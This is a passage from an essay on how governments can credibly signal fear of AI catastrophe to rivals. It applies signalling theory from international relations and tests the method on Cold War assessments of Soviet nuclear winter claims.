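A clean record does not remove this problem. Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, modelled how someone becomes credible by repeatedly giving accurate and valuable information, and when they benefit from exploiting that credibility. Bils, Judd and Smith (2024), who study how states exploit secret intelligence over time, note that players in such models typically build trust before exploiting it. A government that had honestly reported a dozen small AI incidents would be believed about the thirteenth, but it could also use that trust to tell one very large lie. Patience also matters. In *A reputation for honesty* (Fudenberg, Gao and Pei, 2022), the player building the reputation is patient and meets a series of opponents. A leader near the end of a term may not be patient, although the diplomats who speak for that leader may have decades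 of work ahead.

False fear is also unusually hard to expose. A rival can call a military bluff by refusing to back down. But if a government warns of a 10 percent chance of losing control of AI and nothing happens, it can say that the world was lucky or that its warning worked. False confidence is easier to disprove, but it may take a catastrophe to do so, and by then the damage to the government's reputation would matter little. Leaked documents could expose either lie sooner.

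Fear of an immediate reaction can keep a speaker honest even when it doesn't expect to deal with the listener for long. In *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, Trager (2010) observes that states often look for new allies, build arms or strike first when they come to see another state as hostile. Even a purely verbal threat can therefore be dangerous to make, so a state that makes one reveals something about its resolve. Trager adds that such talk is informative when the incentives to overstate and to understate resolve are roughly in balance. Every state would threaten a rival that was almost certain to give in, while even a determined state would keep quiet if the rival would probably prepare for war.

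This mechanism applies to AI better than reputation does, so long as the rival has time to react. Professing fear of AI also carries immediate risks, such as prompting a rival to speed up. Where those risks are about as large as the hoped-for gain, a warning should be somewhat informative. If a state expected to gain a decisive advantage before anyone could respond, those risks would hardly restrain it.

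But most of this research is about resolve, meaning how much a state wants something and what it would risk to get it, whereas fear of AI is a belief about a technology. Trager, for example, argues that a large demand is informative because the state making it may lose a compromise it could otherwise have had. By this reasoning, a government that insists on a complete halt to frontier AI, and refuses to discuss anything less, would show that it badly wants its rival to stop. The rival might still not know whether that government was terrified of AI or was greedy and far behind, since either would want the halt.

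### Judging a bare statement

These questions help when a listener has only the speaker's words to go on. The answers should change the listener's estimate of what the speaker believes, usually modestly.

- **Would the speaker want its rival to slow down even if AI were safe?** If so, its warnings deserve almost no weight, however vivid they are.
- **Is it saying something it would rather not say?** Take a warning more seriously from a government that usually promotes AI, and a reassurance more seriously from one that usually wants restraint.
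- **How much precision can its bias support?** A speaker with a moderate bias may be believable when it says that the danger is high, but not when it says 40 percent.
- **Who else heard the same words, and could they make trouble for the speaker?** A warning of lost control that alarms the speaker's own investors is better evidence than one meant only for foreigners.
- **What if the rival says yes?** A government that asks for a pause runs a risk if it would hate to be offered a joint one.
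- **Could anyone expose a lie while the speaker still needs to be believed?** If not, its reputation is little protection.
- **Was its honest record built on matters this large?** Accuracy about small incidents is good evidence about other small incidents.

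## Choosing actions that only a frightened government would take

A frightened government whose warnings sound like everyone else's can still act in ways that an unworried government would avoid. *Introduction* (Reiter, 2025) traces part of this idea to the economist Thomas Schelling, who proposed in the 1950s that states could make their commitments more believable by tying their own hands. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) distinguished tying hands from sinking costs.

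Leaders tie their hands when they make backing down later harmful to themselves, usually because voters would punish a broken promise. Political scientists call that punishment an audience cost. A president who promises on television to train no larger AI systems until they pass safety tests has tied his hands, provided that people would notice a breach and punish him for it. Leaders sink costs when they immediately spend money they cannot recover whatever happens next, for example by mobilising troops. A president who spends $10 billion on a laboratory for testing AI has sunk a cost.

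An honest government loses nothing by tying its hands, because it never breaks the promise, but it bears a sunk cost just as a liar would. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, credits Fearon with clarifying the difference between commitment and signalling. A sunk cost can only reveal what a government already wants or believes, while tied hands can also change what it does later, and might hold it to a pause even if it had no fear of AI.

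### Four ways to pay

Fearon's two mechanisms differ in when the cost arises and in whether it depends on later conduct. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, pointed out that these differences allow four combinations, and named the missing two instalment costs and reducible costs. A government worried about AI could use any of them:

| | The government pays whatever it does later | The cost depends on what it does later |
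|---|---|---|
| **Cost arises now** | Sunk cost: building a national centre for testing AI | Reducible cost: handing over AI chips that it gets back if it keeps its promise |
| **Cost arises later** | Instalment cost: paying inspectors to monitor data centres every year | Tied hands: promising voters a pause and facing their anger if it cheats |

Most real actions mix these costs. When the United States builds a nuclear base to show that it will defend an ally, construction is a sunk cost and upkeep is an instalment cost. A rival may give less weight to upkeep, partly because the payments come later and partly because a future government could stop them. A government that sets up annual data centre inspections might therefore also need to tie its hands, for example by publicly promising to keep funding them.

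A reducible cost is one that a government pays in advance and recovers, in part or in full, by doing what it said it would do. Quek's example is civil defence. Bomb shelters cost money, but they reduce losses in a war, so a state that means to fight gets something back. When President Kennedy announced the blockade of Cuba in October 1962, he also said that the United States had evacuated the families of its personnel at Guantanamo, its base on the island. Soviet military intelligence then reported that American hospitals had been ordered to prepare for casualties. That was one of the key reports to reach Khrushchev right before he decided to write a letter proposing a peaceful settlement.

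A government that expected AI to escape human control could install manual controls for the power grid or practise disconnecting data centres. These measures are useful mainly if something goes wrong, so a government that expects trouble has more reason to take them. A rival might still misread them as preparation for a cyberwar that the government planned to start. Carl Spaatz, the American air force chief, thought Soviet shelters would be one of the best indicators of whether the Soviet Union intended to attack.

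### Signals and indices

In 1970, the political scientist Robert Jervis distinguished signals from indices. A government sends signals for others to read and can often fake them easily. Snyder, in *Robert Jervis*, describes indices as "too costly or too integral to the actor's fundamental make-up to fake". Kennedy's blockade speech was a signal, but the hospital order looks more like an index, since it was presumably meant for hospitals and not for Khrushchev.

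With AI, an index of fear might be a secret decision to move a country's best engineers from building more capable systems to containing the existing ones, or a military's refusal to connect AI to its most dangerous weapons. A rival that discovered either would learn more than it could from a speech. But Jervis also studied how governments manipulate indices. If officials know that a rival is counting their AI safety researchers, they can easily give that title to people doing other work. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (Rosenstock, 2023) raises the same problem with AI companies, and suggests asking how hard it would be to send a signal without doing the thing it stands for. Moving the best engineers is harder to fake than the number of safety researchers, because the work the engineers leave behind slows down.

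### Finding a sacrifice that separates the types

Yoder (2026) points out in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* that a signal can be credible without hurting an honest sender, as long as it would hurt a dishonest one. Restraint in AI development usually requires some sacrifice, but a frightened government gets some safety in return.

Suppose, for illustration, that restraint means giving up an advantage worth 40 units, a catastrophe would do 1,000 units of harm, and restraint removes a tenth of the risk. A fearful government puts the risk at 20 percent and a confident one at 2 percent. Either government would gain 30 units if its rival believed it was afraid, because the rival would slow down.

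| | Fearful government | Confident government |
|---|---|---|
| **Expected harm without restraint** | 200 | 20 |
| **Harm that restraint removes** | 20 | 2 |
| **Advantage given up** | 40 | 40 |
| **Net cost of restraint** | 20 | 38 |
| **Gain from being believed** | 30 | 30 |
| **Overall result of acting** | +10 | −8 |

Only the fearful government shows restraint, so the rival can infer which type it is facing. Restraint leaves either type worse off overall, so neither would give up the 40 if nobody were watching. The fearful government gives it up because its loss is small enough that what it gains from the rival's belief makes up for it.

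Suppose deception is worth 45 to the confident government, perhaps because it is behind and badly needs its rival to slow down. It would gain 7 by pretending, so both types would show restraint and the rival would learn nothing. The fearful government could respond by giving up more. The confident one will pretend for any sacrifice below 47, which is the 45 it gains from deception plus the 2 of harm it thinks restraint removes. The fearful one will go up to 50, which is 30 plus 20. Only a sacrifice above 47 and up to 50 now separates them. If deception is worth more than 48 to the confident government, no sacrifice can separate them, because any sacrifice large enough to deter the confident government is also too large for the fearful one.

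A government gains by giving up an advantage worth V when V is less than G + rpH, where G is its gain from being believed, r is the share of the risk that restraint removes, p is the risk it believes in, and H is the harm from a catastrophe. Fearful and confident governments differ in p and may also differ in G. In the example, the difference in p makes restraint worth 18 more to the fearful government. There is therefore a sacrifice that only the fearful government would make only if the confident government's gain from being believed exceeds the fearful one's by less than 18.

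So a frightened government should choose restraint that it expects to reduce the danger a great deal. If the same restraint removed a fifth of the risk, it would be worth 40 to the fearful government and only 4 to the confident one, and the two could be told apart as long as deception was worth less than 66. Burning money in public removes no risk and costs both types the same, so it could prove fear only if being believed were worth more to the fearful one. It may well be, since a frightened government also feels safer when its rival slows down, but a laggard with a lot of ground to make up could easily value deception more.

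The rival also has to know how much a country gives up by restraining itself. A country that cannot buy enough chips to build the largest AI systems may give up only 10 by promising not to build them. The confident government would then have a net loss of 8, which it would gladly accept to gain 30. Yoder similarly argues that rising states often cooperate because stronger states constrain them, so their good behaviour is a poor guide to what they will do later.

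A country in the lead may have the opposite problem. If restraint meant a loss of 60, even the fearful government would refuse, because its net loss of 40 would exceed the 30 it gains from being believed. Its refusal would not show that its warnings were lies, and the same is true of other frightened governments that keep racing.

### An early attempt to apply the theory to AI

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) applied the four mechanisms to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023). Its examples of tied hands include public commitments to test AI models and votes in international bodies. It counts licensing rules and large investments in testing facilities as sunk costs, and accounting tools for the use of AI chips in data centres as an instalment cost. Investment in more interpretable AI models is a reducible cost, because later benefits can offset it.

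Under the separating condition, several of these examples would prove little about fear. A confident government might also build testing facilities, because reliable products sell better and reliable weapons are more useful. *Demonstrating Restraint* makes this point about research into getting AI models to follow written rules. Governments and companies want this research anyway, so the signal is at most the extra amount they spend on it because they have an audience.

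The CSET study's three case studies covered military AI and autonomous weapons, the US government's promotion of "democratic AI", and companies' releases of large language models. Democratic AI meant building commitments to human rights and privacy into the technology. CSET warned that promoting it could alienate partners who did not share those principles and expose the United States to charges of hypocrisy. Those risks were real, but American officials had not taken them on to prove anything. A rival who noticed only the risks could easily misjudge the reasons for the policy.

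The study's best example for judging fear was Anthropic's decision to delay releasing its chatbot Claude until another company had put out a similarly capable product. The study interpreted the delay as an instalment cost that showed Anthropic was willing to avoid a rush in which companies cut corners. A company that saw no danger would have been reluctant to give up the early customers, although one whose product was not ready could have presented an ordinary delay as caution. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* adds that governments and companies can send a powerful signal when their words and actions match. By that standard, the United States was sending a very poor signal in September 2026, when company heads were asking for a slower pace and the president was calling the danger a hoax.

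### Promising not to dominate

*Demonstrating Restraint* considers how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use a decisive advantage to dominate them. Its findings are mostly discouraging, but only some of them apply to the different problem of proving fear.

Suppose the leading state would lose 20 if its rival attacked. An aggressive leader would also gain 50 by dominating the rival later, while a restrained leader would gain nothing from domination. The restrained leader will accept a sunk cost of up to 20 to prevent the attack. The aggressive leader will accept up to 70, because it avoids the attack and also gets to dominate. An aggressive leader posing as a restrained one will therefore accept any sunk cost that a restrained leader would. Instalment costs fail for the same reason.

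Fear is easier to prove in one respect than the restrained leader's intentions in the domination example, where nothing offsets the leader's sacrifice. Restraint in AI development protects a frightened government from a danger it believes in, so it can lose less overall than a liar even if both make their sacrifices in advance. But restraint fails to prove fear in the same way once the liar has much more to gain from being believed.

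Tied hands and reducible costs work better in the domination example, provided they are large enough. If domination would trigger a penalty of at least 50, even the aggressive leader would have no reason to go ahead. Both types would agree to the penalty and keep their word, and the rival would be safe without learning which type it faced. Governments could use the same approach for a pause in AI development. If the rival only wants the leader to stop, a large enough penalty for cheating will do, and the leader doesn't have to prove that it is afraid. But the penalty doesn't help much if the leader wants to persuade the rival that AI is dangerous, because a confident government might agree to it too.

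The penalties have to be very large because of what *Demonstrating Restraint* calls the power shift problem. A penalty that seems large today may look trivial to a country that AI has made vastly richer or stronger, and other countries may no longer be able to punish it. Signals of fear face a similar problem, because tricking a rival into slowing down becomes more valuable as AI does. Eventually the gain from deception may be so great that no sacrifice can distinguish a frightened government from one that is pretending. A government that wants to prove its fear would probably do better to act early.

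The type shift problem is that a state's intentions can change after it has sent its signal. New leaders may take over, or the current ones may become more aggressive as domination comes within reach. If the rival would lose 20 by attacking and 200 by being dominated, it will hold off only while it thinks the chance of a restrained leader turning aggressive is at most 10 percent. Fear may also fade after an election or a breakthrough in safety research, or grow after an accident. Instalment costs help here in a way they do not in the domination example, because a government that accepts the losses from restraint every year gives fresh evidence that it is still afraid.

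The most concrete proposal in *Demonstrating Restraint* is to put chips in escrow, meaning a third party holds them as security. The United States would keep many of its AI chips in a country over which it had little control and use them remotely. If it broke its promise, the host could seize or destroy them. A frightened government could back a pause with chips this way, though it would have to decide how many to pledge and when to take them back. The paper also raises the risk that a state with very powerful AI could recover its chips by force. That risk should be smaller if the state has stopped building more powerful AI.

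A more ambitious option is to make domination technically impossible, for instance by building AI systems that always refuse to help with it. Nobody yet knows how to make AI systems refuse that reliably. A government that says it fears losing control of AI would find it especially awkward to ask its rival to rely on AI behaving as designed.

*Demonstrating Restraint* is more hopeful about ordinary conditions, in which rivals are unsure whether AI could give any country such an advantage or whether the United States would abuse it. Several modest measures together might then reassure them enough to prevent an attack. But some measures could backfire. A sudden change to American rules on autonomous weapons, for example, might suggest that officials expected powerful new systems. A dramatic display of fear carries the same risk, because a rival that believes the government is frightened may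 wonder what it has built.

### Side effects that discourage honest governments

Yoder argues that states generally find it harder to show friendly intentions than to show that they are willing to fight. A state that buys weapons to prove its resolve can use them if war comes, but one that disarms to prove it is peaceful becomes more vulnerable, including to countries outside the dispute. An American government that paused AI development to convince China of its fear might likewise worry about other countries catching up. Because of this added risk, honest governments may settle for gestures so small that a liar can copy them.

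A rival may also misjudge the motive for an action. Yoder gives the example of China's attempt to gain control of the South China Sea, which could be about natural resources, military power, trade routes or national identity. Washington would care much more about some of these motives than others, and Beijing has an incentive to name a harmless one. Similarly, a government may limit new data centres because it fears an AI catastrophe or because of complaints about water and farmland. A frightened government can reduce the confusion by choosing a restriction that makes little sense for any other reason, such as capping the most capable AI systems while leaving ordinary data centres alone.

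### Which costs people find convincing

Quek tested the four mechanisms in December 2017 on 1,707 American adults, whom he recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. All of them read about Country X, which threatened to go to war unless Country Z withdrew from a disputed territory. Each participant read about one kind of cost, set at 0, 2 or 10 on a scale where 10 meant "extremely costly". Participants then rated how likely X was to carry out its threat if Z stayed, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely). These were the average ratings:

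| | Cost of 0 | Cost of 2 | Cost of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sunk cost** | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| **Tied hands** | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| **Instalment cost** | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| **Reducible cost** | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

A cost of 10 made the threat clearly more believable than no cost did when the cost was sunk or reducible (p < 0.001 for both), and somewhat more believable when it came from tied hands (p = 0.035). The rise for instalment costs could be chance (p = 0.147). A cost of 2 made the threat more believable only when it was reducible. For the other three mechanisms, a cost of 2 scored slightly lower than no cost. Those drops could also be chance, but a government that offers a token restriction on AI should not count on being believed more for it. Comparisons within a row are more reliable than comparisons between rows, because the wording of each scenario probably affected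 the answers. Ratings in the first column ranged from 3.11 to 4.45 even though Country X bore no cost in any of those groups.

An earlier signalling-game experiment by Quek supports the theory less. Players given high resolve were more likely to pay a sunk cost, as the theory predicts, but paying made little difference to whether their opponents backed down. Costless threats deterred 51 percent of opponents in an online version and 56 percent in a laboratory at MIT. Officials may be more sceptical than these players, though Quek cites a 2018 study in which a group of very senior elites responded to costly signals much as the general public did.

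Quek's participants all judged threats, whereas a pledge to pause AI development is closer to an assurance. Experiments that Yoder reviews found that audience costs are weaker for assurances than for threats, or absent, because the public tends to punish leaders more for making concessions than for looking tough. *Demonstrating Restraint* cites a 2025 survey experiment by Takei that reached a more favourable conclusion about assurances. Even so, a leader who promised a rival to hold back on AI and then broke the promise might face little anger at home, particularly if voters thought their country was winning.

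## Testing the method on nuclear winter

In 1984, American intelligence analysts faced a problem much like the one Washington and Beijing now have with AI. Soviet scientists were telling foreign audiences that even a small nuclear war could freeze the planet and end human life. Nobody could test this without a war, and Moscow would gain if the claim frightened Americans into building fewer weapons. The analysts' reasoning is now public, and climate scientists have had forty years to check the warning.

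### An American hypothesis

Nuclear winter is a severe cooling of the climate after a nuclear war. Smoke from burning cities absorbs sunlight high in the atmosphere, leaving the ground below dark and cold. Paul Crutzen, an atmospheric chemist in West Germany, and John Birks of the University of Colorado drew attention to the smoke in 1982. The next year, Richard Turco, Owen Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Carl Sagan estimated the cooling in the journal *Science*. Their study, usually called TTAPS after their initials, grew out of research on dust storms on Mars.

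The CIA's *The Soviet Approach to Nuclear Winter* (1984) summarises the main TTAPS scenario. The two sides explode 10,400 weapons totalling 5,000 megatons, with about a fifth of the yield used against cities and industry. The fires release 225 million tons of smoke, and for more than a week less than 5 percent of normal sunlight reaches the ground in the northern middle latitudes. Temperatures fall by up to 30°C and stay below freezing for about three months. In another scenario, with different assumptions about smoke, exploding only 100 megatons over cities also has large effects on the climate. Sagan suggested that nuclear winter might begin at between 500 and 2,000 warheads.

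If the prediction of nuclear winter was right, a country that launched a massive first strike would ruin itself even if nobody fired back. But the amount of smoke could vary by a factor of ten or more, and rain might wash much of it out within two weeks. The TTAPS model also represented the Earth's whole surface as a single average point.

### Aleksandrov's borrowed model

The leading Soviet researcher was Vladimir Aleksandrov, a mathematician at the Computing Centre of the Soviet Academy of Sciences. His superiors moved him into climate research in 1976 and sent him to the United States in 1978 to study American climate models. He went back to the United States in 1980 and 1982 and used a Cray-1 supercomputer at the National Center for Atmospheric Research. In 1983 Yevgeny Velikhov, a vice president of the Academy, probably told him to work on nuclear winter. Aleksandrov seems to have obtained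 the TTAPS figures that April. By August he had a report printed in English, a speed the CIA considered highly unusual for Soviet science.

Goure (1986), in *An Update of Soviet Research on and Exploitation of "Nuclear Winter," 1984-1986*, credits Aleksandrov and his co-author, Georgiy Stenchikov, with the first three-dimensional simulation of nuclear winter. Their simulation also allowed ocean temperatures to change, which the first American simulations did not. But the two men had adapted an American model from 1971, taken their smoke figures from Western studies and chosen a 10,000-megaton war, twice the size of the main TTAPS scenario.

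They also made a serious mistake by treating dust, which mostly scatters sunlight, as if it absorbed sunlight, as smoke mostly does. Michael MacCracken of the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American weapons laboratory, calculated that this was like putting about a billion tons of smoke into the air. Their model showed temperatures over the United States dropping by about 40°C, while Western models that allowed for the oceans showed drops of around 10°C.

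Soviet spokesmen nevertheless said their scientists had independently confirmed nuclear winter. A second study that takes its model and data from the first adds much less evidence, because it will probably repeat the first study's errors. The CIA called the Soviet work closer to replication than verification, though it noted that a few Western scientists considered it original.

In 1985 Stenchikov corrected the mistake with P. Carl, an East German colleague. In one of their new simulations, average land temperatures in the Northern Hemisphere fell by 8 to 9°C in the first 20 days, compared with 15°C in the earlier work, and recovered after about 50 days. Stenchikov described the revised results in a book that Velikhov edited. In the introduction, Velikhov still predicted a fall of 20 to 50°C, and other Soviet publications kept using the 1983 results.

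### What the scientists told one another

Soviet and American scientists met often enough for the Americans to compare what the Soviets said in public and in private. At a Washington conference in the autumn of 1983, Sagan asked the Soviets for measurements from their old atmospheric nuclear tests, data on smoke from large fires, and their view of which war scenarios were likely. He received none of this. Goure points out that Soviet scientists could not publicly discuss their country's war plans. They might therefore have been just as silent if they were terrified as if they had something to hide.

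In August 1984 a small American group, mostly from Livermore, met 27 Soviet scientists in Moscow. Both Soviet papers on large fires were missing from the programme at the meeting, although smoke from fires was the biggest uncertainty. Nikita Moiseyev, the Computing Centre's deputy director, treated the main scientific question as settled. The climatologist Mikhail Budyko disagreed in front of the visitors, saying that small changes in a model's settings could greatly change its results and that there had been too much duplication.

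Budyko's doubts deserve more weight than Moiseyev's certainty, because the doubts did not help the Soviet campaign. Soviet scientists' private admissions that their model contained errors deserve more weight for the same reason. At least some of these men said what they thought, but their candour mostly shows what scientists believed, and their government may have believed something else.

At another meeting, in Boston in January 1985, a Soviet scientist mentioned that military representatives at one institute wanted to model smaller nuclear wars to see whether the effects might be only regional. Goure treats this as an unconfirmed hint. If it was true, some officers took the subject seriously enough to ask for research and doubted the public claim that almost any nuclear war would freeze the planet.

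### How the analysts reached their judgement

The CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency and the Energy Department's intelligence staff worked together on the December 1984 assessment. They asked what Soviet leaders thought of nuclear winter, how much Moscow was using it as propaganda and what it might mean for Soviet policy. They did not try to settle whether nuclear winter was real, which kept Soviet sincerity separate from the question of danger.

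The analysts got most of their information from scientists and diplomats, and some from foreign media. They had also debriefed a Soviet scientist who had recently defected. He knew the people and organisations in the field, so he was well placed to explain how good the research was, but nothing in the declassified text suggests he knew what the Politburo thought.

The analysts concluded that Moscow was interested in nuclear winter mainly for political purposes abroad. They had good evidence for this:

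- Moscow had given the work to computer specialists with little background in climatology, when the state weather service was the obvious home for it.
- Visitors to some international conferences found that their Soviet hosts had already drafted the final report.
- Soviet broadcasts and press releases for foreigners discussed nuclear winter about once a week from August to October 1984.
- Higher officials had apparently vetoed joint experiments with Americans, which might have produced milder results.

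Slowing American weapons programmes was only one possible benefit. Moscow also gained a responsible image, and its scientists gained access to American computers and climate models. A government can therefore have reasons to support alarming research even if the alarm changes nobody's policy.

The assessment is less convincing about what Soviet leaders believed. Its key judgements describe a wide gap between what officials said publicly and what they believed privately, but its introduction states that the leaders' private perceptions "are not known". The evidence for the gap came largely from scientists who had admitted their doubts. Velikhov claimed to have briefed the foreign minister, the defence minister and the former chief of the general staff, but he had an interest in seeming influential. Even if he did brief them, they may not have been persuaded.

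The analysts filled this gap by reasoning that Soviet leaders had essentially the same science as American leaders, and so probably expected cold and darkness in some regions but not the end of life on earth. If this sensible guess was right, Moscow was exaggerating its fear, professing to expect extinction while privately expecting something less. But the analysts had in effect assumed that the Politburo's view was much like their own. Someone who knew only that American and Chinese leaders had read the same AI research could make the same mistake.

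One of their forecasts was only partly right. They expected open Soviet research to avoid casting serious doubt on nuclear winter, but within a year Stenchikov had published much milder results. They would have been right about the Soviet press, which ignored him.

### A second opinion from the Pentagon's contractor

Leon Goure, an analyst of Soviet affairs at Science Applications International Corporation, wrote two reports for the Defense Nuclear Agency, part of the Pentagon. *Soviet Exploitation of the "Nuclear Winter" Hypothesis* (1985) relied on published material and his conversations with Soviet scientists at a 1983 seminar in Erice, Italy. He concluded that Moscow saw nuclear winter primarily as a political opportunity. He reached a similar conclusion in his 1986 update, but he also found evidence that some Soviet scientists were genuinely interested in the problem, and he praised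 their honest dedication.

Goure's agreement with the CIA is weaker corroboration than it seems, because the two probably heard some of the same stories. He thanked Livermore scientists who had met the Soviet modellers, and the CIA's analysts also drew heavily on scientists. The Pentagon also had a reason to welcome his findings, since it was defending its weapons programmes against the movement that Moscow was encouraging. His most useful evidence is what anyone could check, such as what Soviet newspapers printed.

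That evidence shows that Moscow spoke differently to foreign and domestic audiences. In May 1984 the Soviet news agency reported in detail, in English, on a scientific meeting in Leningrad that neither *Pravda* nor *Izvestiya* mentioned. In July a Soviet military journal told civil defence instructors that knowledge of modern weapons "must not morally disarm our people before the aggressor". The separation was incomplete, because *Izvestiya* printed a long article on the danger that same month. But Moscow kept most of the warnings from the people who might have used them to question its own weapons, so frightening foreigners caused it little trouble at home.

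### Whether Moscow acted afraid

A government that feared nuclear winter could have changed its weapons, its targets or its preparations for survival. Some of these changes would have been better evidence of fear than others.

| Possible change | Value as evidence of fear | What observers found |
|---|---|---|
| **Deep cuts in missiles** | Strong if made alone, but a frightened government might wait for its rival | The CIA expected no major cuts, and Goure saw no effect on the build-up |
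| **Smaller, more accurate warheads** | Weak, because Moscow already had military reasons to want them | The trend had begun before nuclear winter became an issue |
| **Fewer strikes on flammable cities** | Strong, if outsiders could see the plans | The plans were secret |
| **Food stores for a year** | Fairly strong, because they would help whatever the Americans did | Goure found no sign of influence on civil defence |

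The lack of Soviet missile cuts is weak evidence that Soviet leaders did not fear nuclear winter. The CIA expected no cuts for two reasons: the science was unconvincing, and Soviet leaders did not see the United States changing its weapons programmes in response to nuclear winter. It considered the second reason more important. A Soviet leader who feared nuclear winter might well have kept his missiles while the Americans kept theirs, just as a government that fears an AI catastrophe might keep racing to build AI.

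Food stocks are a better test. The CIA noted that Soviet planners had to provide for about 30 days in case of fallout, but would have to provide for about a year in case of nuclear winter. It suggested that a substantial increase in food stocks might be an early sign that senior leaders were worried. A government could build up those stocks without trusting its rival or giving up any weapons. Outsiders might have mistaken a buildup for preparation to fight a long war, but the absence of one is evidence against the idea that Soviet leaders expected a survivable nuclear winter and were acting on it. It is weaker evidence about leaders who expected extinction, since they would have seen little point in storing food. The Soviet Union also imported a lot of grain, so a year's reserve would have been expensive.

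Goure could see only the public side of Soviet policy, and both he and the CIA allowed that there might be secret research. The Soviet leadership also changed three months after the assessment, when Konstantin Chernenko died in March 1985 and Mikhail Gorbachev replaced him. In a 2000 interview with the journalist Mark Hertsgaard, Gorbachev said that the Soviet and American models had been "a great stimulus" to act. This is modest evidence, because he was recalling his own motives long afterwards and in a way that flattered him. Goure had predicted in 1986 that the nuclear accident at Chernobyl that April would influence Soviet leaders more than the scientists' calculations did.

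### Washington used the same science

The American government also found that nuclear winter supported policies it already wanted. In March 1985 the Defense Department sent Congress a report, *The Potential Effects of Nuclear War on the Climate*, which accepted that severe cooling was possible but stressed the uncertainties. The report argued that the danger strengthened the case for deterrence, for modernising American forces and for the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's planned missile defence.

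Soviet writers drew the opposite conclusion about missile defence. They argued that any shield would let through enough warheads to cause a nuclear winter, and that lasers in space might themselves start huge fires. The first objection was serious, because a defence that stopped 90 percent of the 10,400 weapons in the main TTAPS scenario would still let through 1,040, which is within Sagan's range for the start of a nuclear winter. The CIA had made a related point, that Soviet defences would have to be much more extensive to prevent nuclear winter as well as protect military forces.

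An observer in Moscow could therefore have assessed Washington much as the CIA assessed Moscow. American officials cited the danger when doing so helped their policies, and did not visibly change their forces because of it. Yet Reagan himself had brought up nuclear winter in a February 1985 newspaper interview, comparing it to the summer that a volcano ruined in the nineteenth century. He may have been sincerely worried and still wanted the missile defences his officials were promoting.

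### The claim that the KGB invented it

Sergei Tretyakov, a Russian intelligence officer who defected in 2000, claimed in Pete Earley's book *Comrade J* (2008) that the KGB, the Soviet security service, had promoted the idea of nuclear winter to stop the United States from putting Pershing II missiles in Western Europe. He said the KGB spread false findings from the Soviet Academy of Sciences to peace groups and to *Ambio*, the Swedish journal that published Crutzen and Birks.

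The claim is that the KGB both spread the theory and helped to create it. The first part is plausible, because the CIA and Goure both documented a large Soviet campaign. The second part fits the documents badly. The CIA traced the TTAPS study to American scientists who decided in 1981 to apply what they had learned about dust to nuclear war. It dated Soviet research on nuclear winter to 1983, and found that this research drew almost entirely on American ideas, data and models. If the theory had been a Soviet hoax, the ideas would more likely have passed from Soviet scientists to American ones. The timing also fits badly, since the first Pershing II missiles reached West Germany in November 1983, only weeks after the Washington conference that made nuclear winter famous.

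The historian Lawrence Badash, in *A Nuclear Winter's Tale* (2009), also traces the theory to ordinary science, including research on volcanoes, ozone and the extinction of the dinosaurs. Paul Rubinson's *The Global Effects of Nuclear Winter* (2014) follows its use in antinuclear protest in the United States and the Soviet Union. Both accounts allow for Soviet propaganda, but neither credits the KGB with originating the idea.

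The declassified assessment leaves some questions about the KGB's role unanswered. When the CIA released it in 2010, it withheld eight pages, apparently from the annex on the Soviet nuclear winter network. Those pages might describe what intelligence officers did, but they could show that the KGB invented nuclear winter only if they overturned a well-documented chronology.

Aleksandrov became the subject of another conspiracy theory. He disappeared in Madrid on 31 March 1985, and nobody has explained what happened to him. Goure reports that Soviet propaganda hinted at an American plot to silence him, even though the editors of Velikhov's book had removed his name from the text.

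### What later climate studies found

By 1986, better models had made nuclear winter look milder. A Soviet newspaper attacked American researchers for predicting an average cooling of 14°C instead of the 25°C predicted earlier, and suggested they were serving the Pentagon. The newspaper was wrong to dismiss the new results, but it had a point in adding that 14°C of cooling would still be a catastrophe.

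The more alarming view later regained support. In *Nuclear Winter Revisited with a Modern Climate Model and Current Nuclear Arsenals* (2007), Alan Robock, Luke Oman and Georgiy Stenchikov assumed that a war between the United States and Russia would put 150 million tonnes of smoke into the upper atmosphere. In their model, the Earth's average surface temperature fell by 7 to 8°C for several years and was still about 4°C below normal after a decade. Sunlight heated the smoke and lifted it far above the rain, so it lasted much longer than in the models of the 1980s.

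Scientists still disagree about how much smoke would get that high. In 2018 Jon Reisner and colleagues at the Los Alamos National Laboratory simulated the fires from a smaller war, between India and Pakistan, and found that too little soot would reach the upper atmosphere to cause severe global cooling. The CIA had already called the step from burning cities to clouds of smoke the greatest source of uncertainty in 1984.

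An American official in 1984 would have been right to distrust Aleksandrov's 40°C figure and to believe that Moscow was exploiting it. But it would have been a serious mistake to conclude from this that nuclear winter was a Soviet invention. Stenchikov helped produce the exaggerated results, then corrected them while his government's spokesmen kept using the old ones. He was still finding a catastrophic danger more than twenty years later, when the Soviet Union no longer existed.

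## Testing the method on other Cold War statements about nuclear war

American analysts in 1984 had to guess what Soviet leaders privately thought about nuclear winter. For several other Cold War statements about nuclear war, historians can now compare what leaders said in public with what they said in private, because archives have opened and some of the people involved have talked. Private statements can also mislead, since leaders try to impress their colleagues and allies too.

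### Stalin and Mao make light of the bomb

In September 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, the British journalist Alexander Werth asked Stalin whether this monopoly threatened peace. Stalin replied that the bombs were "designed to frighten the weak-nerved" and could not decide a war. His full answer appears in *The Chargé in the Soviet Union (Durbrow) to the Secretary of State*, which the American diplomat Durbrow (1946) cabled to Washington. In it, Stalin also conceded that the monopoly created a threat, but said it could not last long.

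Stalin had said much the same in private. *Gomulka's Memorandum of a Conversation with Stalin* (1945), by the Polish communist leader, records him saying that armies, not atomic bombs, decided wars. Stalin may have been performing then too, because he wanted the Polish communists to stand firm. But the Soviet ambassador in Tokyo had also played down the damage at Hiroshima, and Radchenko concludes in *Did Hiroshima Save Japan From Soviet Occupation?* that Stalin valued the bomb more as a mark of great-power status than for its military use.

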